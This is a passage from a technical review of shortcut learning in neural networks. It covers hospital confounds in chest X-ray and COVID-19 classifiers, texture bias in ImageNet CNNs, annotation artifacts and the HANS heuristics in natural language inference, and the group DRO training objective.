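Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the department as a shortcut even within one hospital.

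The researchers worked out how the departments' images differed only afterwards, when someone looked through them by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and these images also carried distinctive text.

Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how confidently the network could identify the hospital from each region alone. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough for at least 95% certainty. Image corners were especially informative. Some contained a laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right, and its style varied by hospital. Even with the tokens cut out, the network could still have identified the hospital from most of the image. The researchers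 suggest that image processing or compression may leave traces throughout the picture.

These heatmaps came from the network trained to recognize hospitals, not from the one trained to detect pneumonia. Retellings often merge the two. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers rather than on the lungs. Zech and colleagues did not show that. As the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, a model's features can contain information about a scanner or hospital without the model relying on it for its predictions. The hospital network's near-perfect accuracy shows that the clue was available, and the engineered cohorts show that pneumonia networks used it. It is also too strong to say that the predictions were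 not based on the lungs, because the network trained on the balanced cohort scored 0.732 at Indiana without help from differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals.

### Limits of the study

The researchers had little information about the patients, so they could not tell which differences between the hospitals the networks had used. They did not plan the analysis in advance, and they added the hospital-only predictor after peer review. The three hospitals also labelled pneumonia differently, so part of any drop in performance between hospitals may reflect differing definitions of the disease. Radiologists also normally have a patient's symptoms and history, which the networks lacked.

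Zech and colleagues also warned of a type of shortcut that their study design could not catch. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, which is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects drains might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 X-rays: DeGrave et al.

The pandemic produced a more extreme version of the problem. Several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy, but they had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In the formula above, a network that recognizes only the source has a true positive rate near 1 and a false positive rate near 0, so its AUC is close to 1 with no knowledge of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding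 in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

They rebuilt such a dataset from the 112,120 NIH X-rays, all taken before the pandemic, and 408 images from an online collection of COVID-19 cases, many cut out of scientific papers. They built a second dataset from sources that should have been more alike, with 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in the Valencia region of Spain and 1,596 from a COVID-19 collection from several hospitals in the same region. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

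The networks trained on the two datasets had average AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their training sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76. The networks' margin over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, roughly halved, though the university's Allen School wrote in a 2021 summary that accuracy fell by half. The networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, so using a single region did not solve the problem.

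DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. They found the same gap with simpler models and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second test addresses the concern that images chosen for publication show more obvious disease.

They then edited individual X-rays, in one case swapping the laterality markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Its probability for the positive image fell to almost 99%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the score. These edits test the disease detector itself, which the 2018 heatmaps did not.

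The networks had probably learned something about the disease too. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones. This network changed markers and image borders, but it also changed the lungs in medically sensible ways. Still, they concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Zech et al. also argued that testing at a new hospital is not enough to rule out shortcuts. A network can recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at a new hospital too. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that uses sex to predict disease will still gain some accuracy from it in the external test.

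These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for diagnosis.

Better data collection can remove some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness or contrast. These networks could tell positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The curated datasets could still contain shortcuts that the researchers didn't look for.

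### Chest X-rays in 2025 and 2026

The gap between hospitals persists. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven networks on each of four large public datasets and tested them on all four. The datasets come from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert), the NIH (ChestX-ray14) and Spain (PadChest). The table gives AUCs, averaged over five diseases and the label "no finding", for DenseNet-161, a larger relative of the network that Zech and colleagues used.

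| Trained on | Boston test | Stanford test | NIH test | Spain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | **0.879** | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| Stanford | 0.561 | **0.848** | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| NIH | 0.652 | 0.516 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| Spain | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

Of the 84 external results across all seven networks, 81 are lower than the same network's internal result. The three exceptions all came from tests on the Spanish data. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to name the dataset an image came from, and it was almost always right. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) likewise found that a range of networks could identify the source of images from carefully curated public collections.

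It is unclear how much of these drops shortcuts explain, because the datasets also differ in their patients and in the programs that extracted labels from the written reports. Some results also look unstable. Two networks trained on the Boston data had almost identical internal scores, 0.872 for ResNet-101 and 0.875 for ResNeXt-101, but scored 0.860 and 0.485 on the Spanish data. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so this gap could come from the network design or from chance. The overall pattern is convincing, but the individual scores in the table are not very reliable.

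Researchers have also measured the chest-drain shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Another group found the same pattern in the NIH and Stanford data. Severity could explain some of the difference, if doctors are more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see even without a drain. Whatever the cause, 0.770 is the relevant figure for a hospital looking for untreated patients.

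In the most direct recent test, *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Two radiologists reviewed 800 of the edited images and judged about 93% realistic. For the six conditions the researchers kept, the radiologists found the requested condition in 89 to 99% of cases.

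Cooke and colleagues then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on them. Adding one disease also changed the models' predictions for the others. ElixrB's predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile ranks when the researchers added another condition. Ark+ showed this tendency least, but its predictions for all the other conditions still rose by 20 to 58 percentile ranks when they added a lung mass. The models seem to have learned that a patient with one disease often has others, which is true in hospital data but is weak evidence that a particular patient has pneumonia.

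The generator's own mistakes complicate that reading. The generator often enlarged the heart when this wasn't requested, in 35 to 50% of images for most of the conditions, so some of the extra predictions were correct. But these mistakes can't easily explain a rise in the predictions for every disease, since the radiologists rarely saw medically unrelated conditions in the images.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on the NIH X-rays together with edited copies, and compared it with an existing public model trained on NIH X-rays alone. The AUC for pneumonia rose from 0.678 to 0.746 on NIH test images, but only from 0.664 to 0.675 in Spain and from 0.525 to 0.549 at Stanford. Hernia detection improved more, from 0.784 to 0.898 in Spain, while lung mass detection there got slightly worse. The two models may differ in other training details, so the edited images may not account for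 all of the improvement. The new model also had a milder shortcut in the opposite direction. Each edited image contained exactly one added disease, and the model tended to underestimate the chance of a second.

Other kinds of medical image have shortcuts too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the scanner's make in MRI, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious patches of skin, and signs of a patient's sex or race in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. People cannot see some of these clues, so inspecting images by eye would not find them, although it eventually exposed the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's X-rays.

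## Texture in images and wording in text, 2018–2019

Researchers can crop out a background or cover a metal marker at the edge of an X-ray. Other spurious features are harder to remove because they are part of the object or, in text, part of the sentence the model has to judge. In 2018 and 2019, several groups measured features of this kind. They suspected surface texture, such as fur or skin, in images and the habitual wording of people paid to write thousands of examples in text datasets.

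### The cue-conflict test

Most image networks of the time, including ResNet-50 and the others in the studies above, were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over a picture and stack many layers of them. Brendel and Bethge had built BagNets, CNNs that can use only small patches of a picture and not how the patches are arranged. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of a dog, still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. Results like this did not fit a common view that the layers of a CNN combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects.

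An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both the shape and the texture of a cat, so a correct classification does not reveal which cue the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different answers.

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The elephant textures were close-ups of skin, while the bottle textures were many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks recognized, so if a network later ignored a cat's outline, it would not be because it had failed to recognize the original cat.

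Geirhos and colleagues combined the pictures by style transfer, an algorithm that uses a trained network to adjust the pixels of a new image. The algorithm matches the features the network detects at each position to those in the object photograph. It also matches which features tend to occur together, regardless of position, to the texture picture. The result might be a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the results the 80 in which both cues came from the same category.

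Ten people took the main test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' thousand possible labels to the 16 categories.

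The table gives the share of shape and texture answers among those that matched one or the other.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the same images through their own ResNet-50. Its answers matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, so about 40% matched neither. Its shape share, usually called shape bias, is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

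Geirhos and colleagues also ran the test with different instructions. People told to go by shape answered almost exactly as before. People told to go by texture still chose the shape quite often, so people seem to find shape hard to ignore. In another control, they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images.

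By the definition used so far, whether a feature is spurious depends on where people will use the model, so an elephant's skin texture can be spurious even though it belongs to the elephant as much as its trunk does. Texture predicts the label well in clean photographs, but much less reliably in a sketch or a picture taken through rain, where the outline often survives. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture as a "shortcut" because it is enough to get the labels right.

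### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

To test that explanation, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture no longer helped to identify the object. They made this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by rendering every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, which kept most of each object's overall shape. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one behind the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test merely by getting used to one algorithm's quirks.

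When a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary ImageNet. The same design can therefore learn either preference, depending on its training data. The features learned from stylized pictures also transferred better. The network trained on them had the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary pictures, while the network trained on ordinary pictures did so for only 16.4% of stylized ones.

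The BagNet results confirm that the repainting removed most of the useful local detail. The BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ImageNet but 10.0% when trained and tested on stylized pictures.

The practical benefits were more mixed than the paper's subtitle, "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", suggests. The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. The detection column gives mean average precision when the network is used in an object detector. Corruption error is a standardized average over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

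| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Detection | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 16 points. It was more accurate than the ordinary network on noisy images but less accurate on images with blur or altered brightness, so its overall corruption error was slightly higher. The networks trained on both kinds of picture performed best, which suggests that variety in the training data helped at least as much as shape bias did. The last version's gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet is also weak evidence that shape bias improves accuracy, because that network had an extra round of training.

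### The part played by data augmentation

Hermann and colleagues investigated which part of ordinary ImageNet training makes CNNs prefer texture. They first checked whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. One of their tests used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, so that the "shape" and the "texture" are equally complex. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

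They then examined data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training pictures so that a network sees more variety. The standard recipe crops each picture to a random rectangle, sometimes covering as little as 8% of it, and enlarges the crop. Such a small crop may show a dog's flank but not the dog's outline. When the researchers always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the other three networks they tried.

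Hermann and colleagues added other alterations that make texture less reliable, one at a time. They reasoned that people see objects in far more varied light than ImageNet's mostly well-lit photographs show. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same thousand classes.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches |
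|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + stronger alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

These changes made the network classify by shape more often than by texture, without any painted pictures. But most of the gain on sketches came from the first step, which raised shape bias only slightly. Between the fourth row and the last, shape bias rose by 26 points, accuracy on sketches rose by less than one, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost five. A higher score on the cue-conflict test therefore does not reliably predict how much better a network will do on unfamiliar pictures.

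The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with methods that learn features without labels and add a classifier afterwards. For ResNet-50, shape bias was 21.9% with ordinary training, 32.3% for a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, and 14.4% for one trained to match altered copies of the same image. SimCLR, a newer method of matching altered copies, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for SimCLR's advantage. Replacing the convolutions with attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the image against one another, also made little difference.

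The networks' inner layers held much of the information about shape, but their final layers made little use of it. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers to the activity of their inner layers. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a classifier could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. For ResNet-50, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

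### The challenge of 2025

The cue-conflict test became a standard way to compare networks with people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to its design:

- The texture pictures contain more than texture. They also carry colour and pieces of outline, so a network that answers "bottle" for a surface made of little bottles may have recognized the shape of a bottle.
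- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies one part of it. A CNN pools evidence from all positions, so the texture has an advantage.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The 2018 paper supports the first two objections. Geirhos and colleagues noted that their textures for man-made objects were images of many whole objects crowded together, and their networks relied on texture less when it stayed inside the object's outline. The third objection is plausible but untested, since neither study repeated the cue-conflict test with written labels. Icons alone seem unlikely to have produced a figure as high as 95.9%.

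Burgert and colleagues also point out that a forced choice between two cues shows which one a network follows when they conflict, but the network may still do well without that cue. They therefore measure how much a network depends on a cue by removing it and seeing how far accuracy falls.

They chose 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and altered each in four ways. They cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape, and did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and converted the picture to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people classified the pictures under nearly the same time limits as in 2018, this time by clicking on category names. Each person saw only one version of any photograph.

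The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

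Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows also fit what Hermann and colleagues found, since the networks share a design and differ only in training. However, modern training often includes blanking out parts of pictures, which may unintentionally prepare a network for shuffled ones.

The alterations were not equally severe, which weakens the comparison between 80% and 28%. Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of the alterations on 800 ImageNet pictures, with almost the same settings. By their scores, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.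 Xiao and colleagues had addressed a similar problem by adding a control with the same editing flaws, but this experiment has no such control.

The researchers report similar patterns with other ways of removing each cue, including a blur that removes more texture, though in separate experiments without human participants. The scoring rule also made some difference. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above one half. When they accepted whichever category ranked first, the basic ResNet-50 kept 84% without texture and 36% without local shape.

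Texture also matters more when the classes are finer. On all thousand ImageNet classes, the average class lost 38% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, compared with 20% on the 16 broad categories. This makes sense if a network needs a dog's coat to identify its breed. Disrupting local shape on the thousand classes led to a larger loss, 76%. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than networks in other fields did, and that many of those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

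Hermann and colleagues reproduced one part of the 2018 claim, that CNNs with standard ImageNet training choose the texture's category far more often than people do when shape and texture conflict. These networks also seem to rely on small details in a way that people do not, since the basic ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy on the finely shuffled pictures and people kept 76% of theirs. The evidence no longer supports the stronger readings that these details are mainly texture or that every CNN must work this way. Geirhos and colleagues never made the second claim, and wrote that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

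### Annotation artifacts in text

Language models had a comparable problem with natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. The task requires comparing the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal almost nothing about the label.

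For SNLI, Stanford's standard dataset for natural language inference, crowd workers read a photograph's caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. MultiNLI, which Sagawa and colleagues later used to study groups, applied the same procedure to a wider range of texts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers had fallen into habits that revealed the labels, and they called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

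Workers often wrote true, or "entailed", hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They wrote "neutral" hypotheses, which might be true, by adding a purpose or a detail that the caption did not mention. In false ones, they often used words like "nobody" and "never", or said that someone was sleeping. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Length was another clue, as neutral hypotheses had a median of nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

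The instructions may have encouraged some of the workers' habits, since their examples showed the same ones. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors" and the sample neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words by calculating the pointwise mutual information between each word *w* and each label *c*:

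$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The value is zero if the word doesn't help predict the label. With three equally common labels, the maximum is log 3, which a word reaches when it occurs with only one of them. (In practice they added 100 to every count so that very rare words would not top the list.) Some phrases reach the maximum. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all in contradictions.

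### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

No single word appears in enough examples to solve the task, so Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the clues together predict the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) credits two other groups with finding the same weakness.

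These scores show that a shortcut was available. To find out whether NLI models that read both sentences used it, Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it had not. They tested three strong models. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. On the main MultiNLI test, it scored 87.6% on easy examples and 64.1% on hard ones.

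Gururangan et al. concluded that the models "rely heavily" on artifacts and that most of their success comes from the easy examples. The second statement is true but proves little, because 67% of SNLI's test examples are easy, and these account for about 72% of DIIN's correct answers. DIIN must also have made considerable use of the premise, since the hard examples are by definition those that fastText gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. Some of the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. Still, DIIN's accuracy is more than 20 points lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones, a large gap that one would expect from a model that partly compares the sentences and partly guesses from the wording.

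Román Jaimes repeated the basic measurement in December 2025 with ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained language model. It classified 89.4% of SNLI examples correctly when trained on both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. The second figure is lower than fastText's 67.0%, but the artifacts have not faded, because the dataset has not changed. A hypothesis-only score shows only the minimum that the hypothesis reveals about the label, since another classifier may extract more.

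Román Jaimes argues that NLI models should be judged against a baseline of 61.6% rather than the 33.3% of random guessing. This is a sensible warning, but his claim that any performance between the two figures probably comes from spurious correlations goes too far. A model that reads both sentences may label an easy example correctly for the right reason.

His second experiment tests this more directly. A large language model rewrote the premises of examples with strong artifacts so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For instance, it moved two boys on a trampoline indoors, which made "The boys are outside" false. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times and get at most one right. ELECTRA-Small got both right in 63.5% of pairs. After further training on a mix of rewritten and original examples, it got both right in 81.0%, while its ordinary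 accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Because the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, the gain might be smaller on independently written pairs.

Deleting the easy examples from the training data would not work as well as balancing the clues across the labels, which Gururangan and colleagues suggest because no individual example is wrong. They point out that if someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Deletion would also remove useful lessons, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

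### HANS and its three heuristics

A model that compares the two sentences can still take a shortcut in how it compares them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models assume entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They described three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis built from its words.
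- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

MultiNLI's training data gave good reason to suspect that models would learn the lexical overlap rule. In that data, 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. Together, the supporting and contradicting examples make up 0.6% of the training set, so a model can do poorly on them with almost no increase in its average loss.

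To test whether models use these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from 30 sentence templates, generating 1,000 examples from each. The rule gives the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses.

They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned, was the strongest, scoring 84.1% on MultiNLI's own test. The HANS figures below are averages over the five templates in each set.

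| Heuristic | Example where it fails | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 100% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell, because HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, although its average of about 55% over the whole test is close to what guessing would give. The other three models also answered "entailment" almost every time, and most of their scores in the last column were below 10%.

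BERT correctly rejected about half the hypotheses taken from a clause after a word like "if" or "unless", but it scored 0% on the simplest template, which swaps the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since earlier work had found that it did well on grammatical tests that require the distinction. McCoy and colleagues think that training on MultiNLI did too little to make BERT use that knowledge. Hermann and colleagues found much the same pattern in image networks, which represented shape but mostly did not use it.

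HANS is an artificial test, and some of its sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, while three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%). Relying on the heuristics would have made them much less accurate on non-entailment, so the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain BERT's results.

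McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT did very well on HANS after this, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84.4%. To check whether BERT had merely memorized the templates, they repeated the experiment several times, leaving out some templates. In one run, BERT's score on examples with swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%, although it had not trained on that template.

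In the same run, however, BERT learned a new shortcut. The researchers had also left out two templates about clauses that come after a linking word. BERT correctly rejected every hypothesis taken from a clause after "unless" and similar words, up from half before. But it also rejected 97% of those taken from a clause after words like "because", which do follow from the sentence and which it had never rejected before.

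## Measuring and training for the worst group: Sagawa et al., 2019

The studies above each built a test for one suspected shortcut, and their measures, such as shape bias, BG-gap and AUC at another hospital, are not directly comparable. Sagawa and colleagues used a single measure, worst-group accuracy, for both images and text. They also changed the training objective to target the worst group directly. Both steps require naming the spurious feature in advance and recording it for every example, which they did for three datasets.

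### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa et al. built Waterbirds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset, which gives the species of each bird and marks the pixels it covers. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

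The table gives the resulting group sizes, which come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). That paper's own table swaps the names of the two kinds of bird.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
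| All | 4,795 | 100% |

In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy, so the average still estimates accuracy on the training distribution.

CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces with recorded traits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so gender predicts the label much more reliably for men than for women.

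For MultiNLI, the spurious feature is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that Gururangan and colleagues had found crowd workers tended to use when writing contradictions. Three labels and two values of the feature make six groups. Only 14,671 of the 206,175 training examples (7%) have one of these words in the hypothesis, and 76% of those are contradictions. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 examples.

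### The group DRO objective

Let *L<sub>g</sub>*(*θ*) be the average loss on the *n<sub>g</sub>* training examples in group *g*. The ERM formula from the first section then becomes a weighted sum over groups:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$$

Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so they hardly affect the total.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) considers a whole set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet later, and minimizes the expected loss under the worst of them:

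$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

If 𝒬 contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, training may guard against test distributions that would never occur. Sagawa and colleagues therefore allow only mixtures of the known groups. A test set may contain any proportion of waterbirds on land, but those birds must resemble the ones in training. A mixture gives each group a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* of at least zero, and the weights sum to 1.

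The worst mixture is always a single group. Suppose the four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. An even mixture has a loss of 0.65, and moving weight towards the last group raises it until that group has all the weight and the loss is 2.0. No mixture can go higher, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. In general,

$$\sup_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

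and group DRO looks for the parameters that make this maximum as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The method needs a group label for every training example. The finished model receives only the input.

### The training algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would mean running the whole training set through the network before each update. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a running weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for each group and repeats four steps:

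1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one training example from it.
2. Calculate the loss *ℓ* on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(*η<sub>q</sub>ℓ*), where *η<sub>q</sub>* is a step size fixed in advance.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
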